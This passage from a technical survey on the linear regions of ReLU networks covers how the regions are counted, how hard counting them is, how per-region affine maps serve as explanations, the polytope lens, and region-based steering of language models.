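Serra and colleagues also counted regions exactly in trained digit classifiers. Each network had 22 neurons split between two hidden layers, and they used ten networks for each way of splitting them. Their method uses a mixed-integer encoding like the one verifiers use, but the solver finds every combination of neuron states that some permitted image produces. Even for networks this small, the median counting time for the slowest split was about 450,000 times that for the fastest.

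Among the networks with at least four neurons in each layer, those with more linear regions tended to classify more accurately. Networks with a very narrow layer did not follow this pattern, and some had many regions but still performed badly. Serra and colleagues suggest that the narrow layer discards information that a wide neighbouring layer cannot restore, however many regions it adds.

*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the counts for the same classifiers, because exact counting is too slow for much larger networks. Its upper bound uses the trained weights to find neurons that are stable, either everywhere or within particular regions, since a neuron can't divide a region in which it never switches. In networks with a one-neuron hidden layer, this closed 73% or 98% of the gap between the earlier bound and the true count,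 depending on which layer was narrow, but it closed almost none of the gap in networks whose neurons were evenly divided among the layers. For a lower bound, the paper adds random conditions on the neuron states, each of which rules out about half the patterns, until no pattern is left. If that usually takes r conditions, the network probably has around 2ʳ patterns. On networks with many regions, this method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting, and even rough estimates correlated with accuracy.

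Neither study shows whether ordinary training comes near the exponential maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, argue that it does not. They prove that, for random weights and N neurons (with N at least d), the average number of regions per unit of input volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

where T depends on how steeply the neurons' totals change and how tightly the biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. Their reasoning is easiest to follow on a line. Moving along it, a new region begins only when some neuron's total crosses zero. One neuron can create many regions only if its total swings back and forth across zero many times, which takes either very steep slopes or finely coordinated weights. Random initialisation provides neither, and gradient-based training seems to have trouble finding them. Each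 neuron therefore contributes a few crossings per unit of length, whichever layer it is in.

The same reasoning suggests that the whole input space has about N^d/d! regions. For the 40-neuron network with two inputs, this is 800, which is close to the single-layer maximum and about 1/3,000 of the number guaranteed by the folding construction.

The theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tested whether it does. They trained digit classifiers and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts started near N²/2, dipped slightly, recovered, and never grew exponentially. They then trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. For this network, the formula gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Memorising more points produced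 more regions, but never more than a small multiple of the starting number.

These numbers are small only compared with the maximum, and only on slices. A plane through image space meets a tiny fraction of a classifier's regions. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem's limit reverts to 2ᴺ per unit of volume. For a 96-neuron classifier of 784-pixel images, that is about 8 × 10²⁸, which rules out very little. The result shows that depth adds few regions in practice, but an image classifier can still have too many to list.

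### What happens when the task gets harder

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, returned to the memorisation task. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels, and counted every linear region in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Random labels follow no rule, so each added point makes the required boundary more complicated. The counts below are averages over five runs.

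| Training points | Regions before training | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

The number of regions rose with task difficulty up to 500 training points and then fell, eventually far below its value in an untrained network. With 5,000 points, the count after 10,000 epochs was 452. Changing the initialisation or the optimiser raised it to 579 or 962, still below the starting value. In three dimensions, networks of the same size began with about 12,657 regions. After 100 epochs they had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000.

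The collapse in the plane coincided with a failure to learn, as the network trained on 10,000 points formed no useful boundary between the classes. Hanin and Rolnick had seen a milder version, in which the count stopped rising at the hardest setting because the network essentially failed to learn. So a low count alone isn't enough to distinguish a simple solution from no solution at all. Random labels are also an extreme kind of difficulty, and Qi and colleagues do not claim that natural tasks behave the same way.

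In a separate test, they asked how many neurons a three-layer network needs to learn a one-dimensional function with a given number of linear pieces. In theory, 16 pieces require at least 5 neurons, but the smallest network that learned such a function to within 0.02 had 144 neurons. None of the networks, which had up to 192 neurons, learned a function with 24 pieces, so the functions an architecture can represent are a poor guide to the ones it will learn.

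Some researchers measure the density of regions near the data, since most of the input space contains nothing of interest. According to Qi and colleagues, Patel and Montúfar (2025) define "local complexity" as a density weighted by where the data lie, and connect it to how networks learn features. Gamba and colleagues (2022) object that density may not capture how nonlinear a large network is. A boundary where the slope changes by 0.001 adds as much to the density as one where the slope reverses, which supports the objection. Density also depends on scale. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying every bias by the same positive constant stretches or shrinks the pattern of regions without changing their total number, so the number inside a fixed box can change while the network computes the same function up to scale.

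### Six definitions of a region

Counts from different papers may rely on different definitions of a linear region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in common use and applies all of them to one small network. The network has two inputs, x and y, and six neurons in two layers. Its output is 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, −x where 0 < x < y, and −y everywhere else.

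| What counts as one region | Regions |
|---|---|
| All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| The same, ignoring sets with no area, such as lines | 5 |
| A convex piece on which the output is affine, using as few pieces as possible | 4 |
| A largest connected open set on which the output is affine | 3 |
| A largest connected closed set with area on which the output is affine | 3 |
| All inputs on which the output follows the same affine formula, connected or not | 3 |

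Two of the seven patterns occur only on the line y = 0, which explains the drop to five. The count drops to four because one first-layer neuron switches below that line when x passes zero, but the output is −y on both sides since the switch doesn't affect any later neuron. The whole area where the output is −y is connected, but one of its corners bends inwards, so it takes two convex pieces to make it up. The last three definitions agree here, but Stargalla and colleagues give another function for which those definitions give counts of 9, 8 and 7.

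The definitions in the first two rows depend on the network's neurons, whereas the other four depend only on the function it computes. This difference matters most for interpretability. Counting by pattern includes every switch inside the network, even one that has no effect. Counting by function leaves out switches that have no effect, but it gives the same number for any two networks with the same output, however differently they work inside. Hanin and Rolnick show that the two counts are usually similar for typical weights. They can differ when a whole layer is off, because later layers then receive the same values across many patterns.

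Stargalla and colleagues also prove that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast method could also be used to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so such a method probably doesn't exist.

With two hidden layers, even deciding whether the function has more than one linear region is NP-hard. The proof turns any logic formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise has a small bump near each solution. Deciding whether the network ever outputs a nonzero value is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. By the same argument, there is probably no fast general method for checking whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function. Researchers would need such a check before offering a simpler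 network as an exact replacement for the original. With one hidden layer, both problems can be solved quickly.

Even approximating the number of regions is hard. For the four function-based definitions and three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within any factor smaller than 2^d + 1, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that factor is about a million. These are worst-case results, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks, which tend to have fewer regions, might allow faster methods. But having few regions doesn't guarantee that they are easy to count, since some networks in their proofs have relatively few and are still hard.

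### From a count to a mechanism

The number of linear regions reveals little about what a network computes, as a small change to the three-neuron network shows. The network outputs h1 + h2 − h3. Changing the sign of h2 gives a second network with the same hidden neurons and the output h1 − h2 − h3. Every input has the same activation pattern in both networks, and both have seven regions under all six definitions. But on the earlier small box, the original network outputs 2·x1 and the altered one outputs 2·x2, so they depend on different inputs there. Even a complete list of activation patterns would not show this difference, because it comes from an output weight.

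A network with many linear regions can also have a short explanation. The ten-layer folding network has 1,024 linear pieces, but "fold the interval in half ten times" describes all of them. Someone who read the pieces one by one would see slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024, and might take a while to notice the rule. The number of regions measures the length of a region-by-region description, which can be far longer than the best description.

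Region counts can also vary without any change in behaviour. The ReluSplitter benchmark, for example, can raise the number of patterns without changing any output. Training may have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues report that Zhang and Wu (2020) found substantially different region structures in networks trained with different optimisation techniques, though their test accuracy was similar.

An exact count of linear regions meets two of the four tests of a usable mechanistic claim, since it has a stated scope and no error. But it doesn't include any parts to intervene on or anything a reader could interpret. Knowing that this network has 68 regions in the square isn't enough to work out which neurons create the boundaries or what changes across them.

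Counts of linear regions can be used to compare similar networks if both counts use the same definition and input region. For example, for three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, Hanin and Rolnick predict 4,608 regions over the whole plane, while Qi and colleagues counted about 1,151 in their square before training. These figures cover different input regions, so they don't conflict or show that one network is more complex than the other.

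Counts also help in planning an exhaustive analysis, because they estimate how many affine maps someone would have to examine. Serra and Ramalingam propose reporting the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is the number of neurons that would produce that many patterns if each switched on and off independently. For 4,608 regions this is about 12, out of the network's 96 neurons. A computer can examine a few thousand maps on a plane, though a person could not, and neither could examine the maps for all the regions of a whole image space.

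The number of regions is a much weaker guide to how much computation verification takes. A verifier can often settle many patterns together, as in the proof that h5 is always off. One round of bound propagation may prove a property across millions of regions if the property holds by a wide margin, but a property that barely holds may need many splits even when there are only a few regions.

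## What does the exact linear map inside one region explain?

Within each linear region, a neural network computes an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. Counting the regions does not describe these maps. Statisticians interpret linear models by reading their coefficients, and the same method works for the network while its input stays within one region.

Each row of the matrix belongs to one output, and each entry is how much that output rises when one input rises by 1. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, call this entry the feature's effect, a feature being one of the network's inputs. Multiplying the effect by the input's value gives the feature's contribution. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the output.

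In the three-neuron network, the input (2, 1) turns on h1 and h2 but not h3, so f = 2·x1. The effect of x1 is 2 and its contribution is 4, which is the whole output. The effect and contribution of x2 are both zero.

Contributions depend on where an input's scale starts. If someone recorded x1 as its distance above 1, the same input would have the value 1 instead of 2. A network with a larger constant could compute the same function. The contribution of x1 would then fall from 4 to 2, but its effect would still be 2.

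This complicates comparisons with other explanation methods. Monke and colleagues treat their exact contributions as the ground truth for judging LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP averages a feature's influence over combinations of the other features. For a network trained to compute |x|, SHAP agreed with the exact contributions after a correction for its different baseline. On Californian house prices, two related methods that score features over a whole data set barely agreed with the exact method even on how to rank the features. Part of that gap may come from the averaging, since Monke and colleagues give every region equal weight, whether it contains one district or thousands.

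### Reading the weights of a small classifier

Chu and colleagues gave the first full statement of this kind of explanation in their method OpenBox. It runs the training data through the network and records each new activation pattern with its affine map and the inequalities that define its polytope. The map gives one score per class, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. To explain a classification, OpenBox reports the weights in that class's row of the map's matrix.

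Chu and colleagues tested it on networks with ten hidden neurons, trained to distinguish two kinds of clothing in small greyscale images. For ankle boots and bags, the largest weights were on the boot's ankle and heel and the bag's upper left corner. For coats and pullovers, the network classified 86.8% of test images correctly, against 83.9% for logistic regression, but its weights formed a cluttered picture. They then trained a version with a constraint that favoured few weights and allowed no negative ones. It classified 86.7% correctly, and its weights clearly showed collars and shoulders.

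These results are encouraging, but the constrained networks were already nearly linear, so interpreting one region's linear map was almost the same as interpreting the whole classifier. For coats and pullovers, one polytope contained more than 98% of the training images. For boots and bags, the constrained network produced only three activation patterns, one of which covered 7,988 of the 8,000 training images.

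### Where the map stops holding

OpenBox also explains why an input belongs to its region, using the linear inequalities that define the convex polytope. Chu and colleagues prove that N neurons give at most 2N inequalities. The bound allows two per neuron because the proof also covers activation functions with more than two linear pieces, where a neuron may keep its state only while its total stays between two limits. A ReLU has a single threshold, so it needs only one inequality.

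Each region is convex, so if two images share a pattern, every blend of the two also has that pattern, and the same weights explain all of them.

Chu and colleagues discard the inequalities whose boundaries don't touch the region, because other inequalities already guarantee them, and call the coefficients in the rest polytope boundary features. For the input (2, 1), the remaining conditions are x1 > x2, x1 > −x2 and x1 ≤ 3. When x1 is 2, the claim that x2 has no effect holds only while x2 is between −2 and 2. At (2, 3), h2 is off and the output is 5, but the linear map for (2, 1) would give 4.

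The same inequalities give the radius within which an input can move without switching any neuron. If a neuron's total is z and g is the vector of that total's coefficients on the inputs, the distance from the input to the neuron's boundary is |z|/‖g‖. The radius is the smallest of these distances over all neurons. At (2, 1), the nearest boundary is x1 = x2, at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

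Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) report such distances for their method, ReLU Region Reasoning, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*. They used a standard set of flower measurements, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. In a network with one hidden layer, only 27% of test flowers were more than 0.5 from every boundary. Their figures for deeper networks are harder to use because the formula divides each total by the size of the neuron's own incoming weights. In later layers, this gives a distance between hidden activations rather than between inputs, so a flower could leave its region after a smaller change than the formula suggests.

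A boundary's coefficients also show how the explanation changes on the other side. The network's output is continuous, so the two maps must agree along the boundary. If only one neuron switches there, the maps can differ only by a multiple of that neuron's total. In the example, crossing x1 = x2 turns off h2 and removes its total, x1 − x2, from the formula 2·x1, leaving x1 + x2.

### The weights are a gradient

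Inside a region, the matrix is the network's gradient, the rate at which each output changes with each input. Researchers used gradients as explanations before OpenBox. The polytope adds a guarantee that the gradient is constant throughout the region, but gradients still have the same weaknesses as explanations.

One weakness is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. At (−2, 1), all three neurons in the example are off, so the output and the effects of both inputs are zero. Yet raising x1 to 2 brings the output to 4. Someone reading the map at (−2, 1) would conclude that neither input matters, even though the output is zero because x1 is low.

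Gradients can also differ sharply between similar inputs. Moving from (1, 0.9) to (1, 1.1) raises the example's output only from 2 to 2.1, but changes the gradient from (2, 0) to (1, 1). Chu and colleagues wanted to avoid such inconsistency. They cite Ghorbani and colleagues (2017), who showed that two images that look identical and receive the same classification can have very different explanations. Chu and colleagues' method guarantees consistent explanations only for inputs in the same polytope. When they compared test images with their nearest neighbours, about half had exactly the same weights as the neighbour, so the guarantee did not cover the other half. LIME's explanations for neighbouring images were less similar.

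Barua and colleagues measured stability in another way, by repeating each explanation with 50 random seeds. Their feature rankings had a correlation of 1 across runs, while the averages across five data sets ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME and from 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP. This is a practical advantage, because users get the same explanation when they rerun the program. But any method with no random step will score 1, and the test doesn't measure whether a slightly different input would get a similar explanation.

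The linear map is also exact only up to the class scores. Barua and colleagues use the slope of softmax to convert contributions to scores into contributions to probabilities. Because softmax is curved, its slope changes even within a region, so the converted values predict only the effect of very small changes.

### What multiplying out the layers hides

Each entry in the matrix is the sum of contributions from every route between one input and one output through neurons that are on. With 100 neurons on in each of two hidden layers, 10,000 routes contribute to a single entry. Large positive and negative contributions may cancel, and the total doesn't show whether they did. That is why the three-neuron network and the one-neuron network 2·ReLU(x1) have the same map on the small box despite working differently. An exact map predicts the effect of changing the inputs within the region, but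 it doesn't predict the effect of changing a hidden neuron.

Barua and colleagues try to restore the missing steps with flow diagrams. For one flower that a two-layer network classified as *Iris virginica*, petal width mainly fed three first-layer neurons. These fed one second-layer neuron, which accounted for most of the *virginica* score. This is closer to a mechanism than a list of input weights is. However, each link's thickness shows only the absolute size of the weight, so the diagrams can't show cancellation. In the three-neuron network, x2 would have equally thick links to h1 and h2, even though the two cancel.

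A better option is to stop multiplying earlier. Writing the output on the small box as (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) is as exact as 2·x1, and it shows what each neuron adds. OpenBox already computes these intermediate formulas, because their coefficients are the polytope boundary features. But a large network has too many of them to read.

### How quickly exactness becomes unreadable

Each linear map explains one region, so an exact account of the whole network needs one map per region. Barua and colleagues counted the regions that their training data reached in networks with one layer of 8 neurons and in networks with three layers totalling 28 neurons. The percentages are the share of test cases that fell in the most heavily used region.

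| Data | Regions, 8 neurons | Largest share | Regions, 28 neurons | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 12 | 47% | 35 | 27% |
| Wheat seeds | 26 | 19% | 52 | 17% |
| Phone motion sensors | 66 | 13% | 1,226 | 4% |
| Diabetes survey | 14 | 67% | 1,456 | 5% |
| Spam emails | 195 | 11% | 1,981 | 4% |

For the diabetes survey, a reader could learn most of the smaller network's behaviour from two maps, which together covered 88% of test cases. In the larger network, the top two covered 11%. A list of maps from the training data may also be incomplete. The spam test emails fell into 507 regions of the larger network, and 235 of those contained no training email.

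On images of handwritten digits, fully connected networks had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, or nearly one per image. A region with only one image still contains infinitely many possible inputs, so its linear map still holds for small changes to that image. But few images share an explanation with another image, so OpenBox's argument for consistency rarely helps in comparing them.

Monke and colleagues organise the maps into a decision tree, using a method called RENTT. Each level of the tree represents one neuron, and each node tests whether that neuron's total is above zero. The formula for the total depends on which earlier neurons are on, so different branches use different formulas. The path to a leaf gives an activation pattern, and the leaf contains the affine map for that pattern.

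A complete tree would grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so RENTT builds only the branches that the data reach. This makes the tree exact for those data. A new input may need a missing path, and adding it requires the original network's weights.

Even so, the trees soon became unreadable. Networks with 12 hidden neurons gave trees with 39 to 398 nodes. The smallest was for |x|, a function with two linear pieces, while a purely linear function needed 48 nodes. For a network with 96 hidden neurons that classified forest cover, the tree had 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for each of the 581,012 plots of land in the data. Each node tests a weighted sum of up to 54 inputs, so even one path is hard to follow. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees are too complex to understand, so they summarise them with feature effects and contributions instead.

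### Trading exactness for fewer maps

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, give up exactness to get a manageable number of maps. They train a simpler "student" network, with one hidden layer of 256 or 512 ReLUs, to imitate the original. They group the student's activation patterns by similarity into 10 to 150 regimes and fit a new linear model in each. A prediction is a weighted average of these models, though one model usually has nearly all the weight. A separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, shows which inputs place a case in one regime rather than another.

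On hourly bicycle rentals, REALM's typical error was 142 bicycles, compared with 89 for the original network and 203 for a single linear model. So REALM's 50 linear models recovered a little over half of the original network's advantage over the single model. In tests with different numbers of regimes, the error on this data set was lowest with 10 and rose after that.

The regimes can reveal patterns that a single linear model would average away. In the house price model, the age of the houses had a coefficient of +0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another. An analyst could investigate what distinguishes those two groups of districts. The gate was less helpful here because it often failed to predict which of the 150 regimes a district belonged to.

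Even with fewer maps, a single map could still use all or nearly all of its inputs. In the largest regime, the linear model used all 8 inputs for house prices, all 54 for forest cover and about 17 of 19 for bicycle rentals. For handwritten digits, it used about 2,290 of 2,304. Those inputs were outputs of an earlier convolutional layer rather than pixels, so a reader would have to interpret that layer too.

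REALM's accuracy scores measure how well its predictions match real outcomes, such as the number of bicycles rented, and not how well they match the original network's predictions. Two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different inputs. Cheng and colleagues also give no bound on how much the fitted models can differ from the original network. The coefficients therefore describe the fitted models and are only hypotheses about the original network.

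## Do similar regions share a meaning?

Grouping similar activation patterns, as REALM does, leaves a reader with fewer maps to study. Such groups would be more useful if the inputs in each one had something recognisable in common, and Black and colleagues propose that they do. Their polytope lens explains a network through groups of neighbouring linear regions instead of single neurons or directions.

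These regions divide activation space rather than input space. Activation space contains every set of values that a chosen layer could receive. For a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, it has 40,768 dimensions.

### Why scaling can change what a direction represents

Many interpretability researchers take the direction of a vector in activation space to indicate what the network represents, and its length to indicate how strongly. Doubling the vector should then make the network represent the same thing more strongly.

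The three-neuron network shows how a bias can break this rule. At the input (2, 1), the outputs of h1, h2 and h3 are (3, 1, 0). Doubling the input to (4, 2) gives (6, 2, 1) rather than (6, 2, 0), because x1 has passed 3 and h3 has turned on. The hidden vector now points in a different direction. Scaling an input never moves it across the boundaries of h1 and h2, because those boundaries pass through the origin. Lee Sharkey, a lead author of the polytope lens paper, pointed out in an online discussion of the paper that if every boundary passed through the origin, regions would correspond to directions.

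Black and colleagues showed this effect in InceptionV1. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. The new class was often, but not always, related to the old one.

Thresholds also help networks separate overlapping features. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron can detect cars if its threshold is high enough that it turns on only when both are active. But a strong enough signal from one of them would cross that threshold alone. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, and the directions view does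 not specify that range.

### From single regions to groups

Black and colleagues name each region with a "spline code", which is the activation pattern from the chosen layer onwards written as a string of 1s and 0s. The code stands for both a region and a pathway through those layers. Including more layers makes the code longer and the regions smaller.

Two regions that share a boundary usually differ in the state of one neuron. Black and colleagues infer that regions with similar codes apply similar affine maps, provided that no weights are unusually large. They measure similarity by Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose states differ. They propose that the unit of meaning is a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and that a network can treat two inputs alike by mapping both to the same group.

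Regions with similar codes tend to have similar maps, but not always. In the three-neuron network, the pattern (on, on, off) has three neighbours at a Hamming distance of 1. The maps for these four patterns are 2·x1, x1 + 3, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, so raising x2 has no effect in two of the regions, raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. Switching one neuron among thousands will usually matter less, but Sharkey acknowledges that the maps on either side of a boundary can differ by any amount if the weights are large enough.

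Grouping also loses exactness, since a cluster of similar codes has many affine maps instead of one and may have an irregular shape. Unlike clustering by overall similarity, a partial activation pattern would at least define the group precisely.

### Do the inputs in a group have one meaning?

Black and colleagues predicted that a polysemantic direction would pass through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. To find groups, they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without the number of clusters being set in advance. They applied it to activations from one branch of a middle layer of InceptionV1, at a fixed position in the image, and from several layers of GPT2-small. For GPT2-small, they sampled six tokens from each 1,024-token sequence.

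Most clusters appeared to have a single meaning. Some contained particular kinds of animal, others DNA sequences or specific emotional states. Black and colleagues then clustered the codes alone, using Hamming distance, and again found recognisable themes, such as decimal points, spans of time, and references to tables and figures. One cluster from an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one from a later layer grouped different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

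The codes work well even though they record only whether each neuron is above its threshold, because thousands of on/off states together confine the activation vector to a small part of the space.

These clusters are weak evidence for the polytope lens in particular. Black and colleagues expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations to find clusters with a single meaning, because networks are approximately smooth functions. Someone who thinks networks represent features as directions would also expect similar texts to have similar activations. A stronger test would be to take one polysemantic direction and check whether positions along it separate into distinct meanings. When a reader asked about this, Sharkey confirmed that the experiments had clustered whole activation vectors. The labels also depended on how people interpreted examples, and one label, about words followed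 by commas, ended with an alternative and a question mark.

GPT-2's codes still record which neurons are above zero, but the network no longer computes one exact affine map within each region. This is because GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and its attention layers multiply activations from different positions in the text. Black and colleagues leave the extension to attention as an open question.

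Black and colleagues conclude from another experiment that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions in a layer. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as sums of a fixed number of parts, to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT2-small. They then compared these directions with the clusters of codes. If meaning changed greatly from region to region, these directions should have mixed several meanings. Most had just one, and InceptionV1 gave similar results.

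### Are boundaries denser between different meanings?

If regions reflect meaning, training should place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Counting boundaries isn't enough to test this, because images of different classes usually produce activations that are farther apart, and a longer path crosses more boundaries even if they are uniformly spread. Black and colleagues therefore divided the Hamming distance between two codes by the ordinary distance between the activation vectors.

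In the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained network, this density was lower for pairs of images from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference was small enough that Black and colleagues plot it on an axis that starts at 80%, but it grew in layers closer to the output. It was also highly statistically significant (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), though with so many pairs of images, even a slight difference gives a tiny p-value.

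The untrained network is an important control because even a ReLU network with random weights has boundaries. The comparison suggests that training concentrates boundaries between classes and that distance alone does not explain the result. However, dividing by distance is an imperfect correction because it assumes that the number of differing neurons rises in proportion to distance.

Whether density reflects meaning is harder to settle. A boundary is, by definition, a place where some later neuron switches. The later layers therefore process activations with very different codes differently, and a trained classifier has to process different classes differently. Similarly, adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, may cross unusually many boundaries, but Sharkey conceded that this explanation is "somewhat tautological".

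Class is also a crude substitute for meaning. Two photographs of dogs may share few lines and curves but both contain fur, a face and a tail. Black and colleagues use this to explain why the difference is smaller in early layers, which respond to simpler features.

### Where does a direction stop being valid?

The polytope lens also offers a way to find the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. Black and colleagues predicted that scaling an activation vector would tend to change the network's classification where polytope boundaries were dense. They found only partial support for this in an early layer of InceptionV1.

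Scaling the vector down produced a clear peak in boundary density about halfway to the origin. The peak appeared in every direction Black and colleagues tried, even when they replaced the image's activations with random noise, but it was absent from an untrained network. Training had apparently created a shell of densely packed boundaries around the origin, and they are not sure why. Scaling the vector up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the classification still changed many times. They conclude that boundaries seem to mark only the lower end of a direction's valid range.

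A classification can change without any neuron switching, because a boundary between classes can run through the middle of a linear region. Within one region, each class's score changes linearly as the vector grows. Suppose that scaling the vector by s gives one class a score of 2s and another a score of s + 3. The second class scores higher when s is below 3 and the first scores higher when s is above 3, though the activation pattern stays the same.

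The shell also complicates the comparison between classes. A straight path between two vectors of similar length passes closer to the origin when the vectors are farther apart, so it may cross denser boundaries regardless of what the images show. The untrained network has no shell, so comparison with it can't rule this out. Black and colleagues also followed curved paths between images, which largely avoid the problem. In the example they plot, boundary density was again highest where the classification changed most, though they call the trend relatively weak.

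### Do regions add enough to replace directions?

When Black and colleagues posted the work on an AI alignment forum in September 2022, several readers doubted that regions were worth the extra complexity. One objection was based on how transformers, the networks behind most language models, are designed. Before each layer uses the activation vector, a normalisation step rescales it to a roughly standard length. If the vector's length carried meaning, this step would distort that meaning by an amount that depends on everything else the model is representing. Training should therefore favour meanings that depend only on the vector's direction.

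Sharkey thought this was reasonable but added that the layers are still nonlinear after the rescaling, so an explanation probably still has to account for thresholds. Boundaries can also divide vectors of equal length. But someone who works with directions can accept all this and treat the nonlinear steps as the way a network turns one set of meaningful directions into another.

Another reader asked what regions offer beyond studying the function between two layers directly, for example by measuring how much its gradient changes. The direct approach also handles smooth activation functions easily. Sharkey replied that the polytope approach can handle smooth functions too, if each entry in a code becomes a number between 0 and 1. Sharkey also agreed that there were other ways to understand the scaling experiment.

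The hardest objection was that nobody had an operation for combining regions equivalent to adding directions. With directions, a network could represent a duck on a sunny day by adding a "duck" vector to a "sunny" vector. Clustering assigns each activation to a single group, so ducks in sunshine and ducks in rain may end up in separate groups with nothing to show that both contain ducks. Sharkey acknowledged that even a small region may represent a combination of features, and suggested looking for directions among the codes themselves, but expected these directions to interact, in which case adding them would not always work.

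After testing the polytope lens, Black and colleagues were still unsure whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. By June 2025, Sharkey was working on a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations, as described in the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

### Regions drawn around the data

Other researchers have since developed the idea of local regions without using neuron states. One motivation is that straight lines through activation space can lead to places the model never normally reaches. The interpretability company Goodfire gives an example of a simulated car in its article *the world inside neural networks*. Moving an activation in a straight line from one car position to another crossed gaps where the model's output became garbled. Some lines passed through a valid activation for a third position,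 and the car suddenly appeared there.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, map the places where activations do occur. They studied two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It describes an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions of variation around it, z gives the activation's position along them, and ε is noise. Each region is a Gaussian cloud that fades out gradually and can overlap others. An activation therefore has a probability of belonging to each region, and there are no walls to cross. Training adjusts the clouds so that they make the observed activations as probable as possible.

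Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of two layers per model. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one covering film and television genres. They then used a language model to check whether 670 regions shared a theme with their three nearest neighbours. It rated 61% as sharing a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. So nearby regions often have related meanings, and a broad subject such as emotions spans several of them.

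The regions also helped locate information inside the models. In one benchmark, a method must find the part of an activation that holds a particular fact, such as a city's continent, and change the model's answer by altering only that part. The table gives accuracy in percent for MFA, for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations into sums of directions, and for DAS, a leading method trained on labelled examples.

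| Model and information | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, position of the right answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, position of the right answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

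When Shafran and colleagues used only the regions' centres, Gemma's scores barely changed for the three geographical facts but fell from 80% to 39% for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Knowing the region was enough for the geographical facts, but the answer's position depended on where the activation lay within its region.

Shafran and colleagues then tried steering, changing activations while a model runs to change what it writes. They moved the activation part way towards a region's centre, and a language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's theme. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders. On Llama, it was about a third higher on average, although one of the two layers was an exception. Using more regions did not consistently help. Prompting the model to discuss the theme worked better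 than any of these methods, as did ReFT-r1, which learns its steering directions from labelled examples.

Part of the advantage may come from how the two methods steer. A region's centre lies among activations that the model normally produces, while adding a direction can push an activation to where the model rarely produces any. The test prompt was also only three words long, so moving towards a centre could erase little earlier context.

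None of this is evidence for activation patterns, because Shafran and colleagues fitted their regions to the places where activations occur, without looking at which neurons were on. Replacing every layer after the one they studied would leave the Gaussian regions unchanged but completely change the spline codes. The two kinds of region can also group the same points differently. In the three-neuron network, the inputs (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1) are close together and could easily fall in one Gaussian region, but h2 is on for the first and off for the second. The inputs (0.1, 0) and (2.9, 0) are much farther apart but share a pattern.

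The success of MFA therefore supports local description in general. To test activation patterns in particular, researchers would also have to steer with groups of codes and compare these groups with an equal number of Gaussian regions. Shafran and colleagues compared MFA with direction-based methods and prompting, but not with groups of codes.

### Concepts as cells

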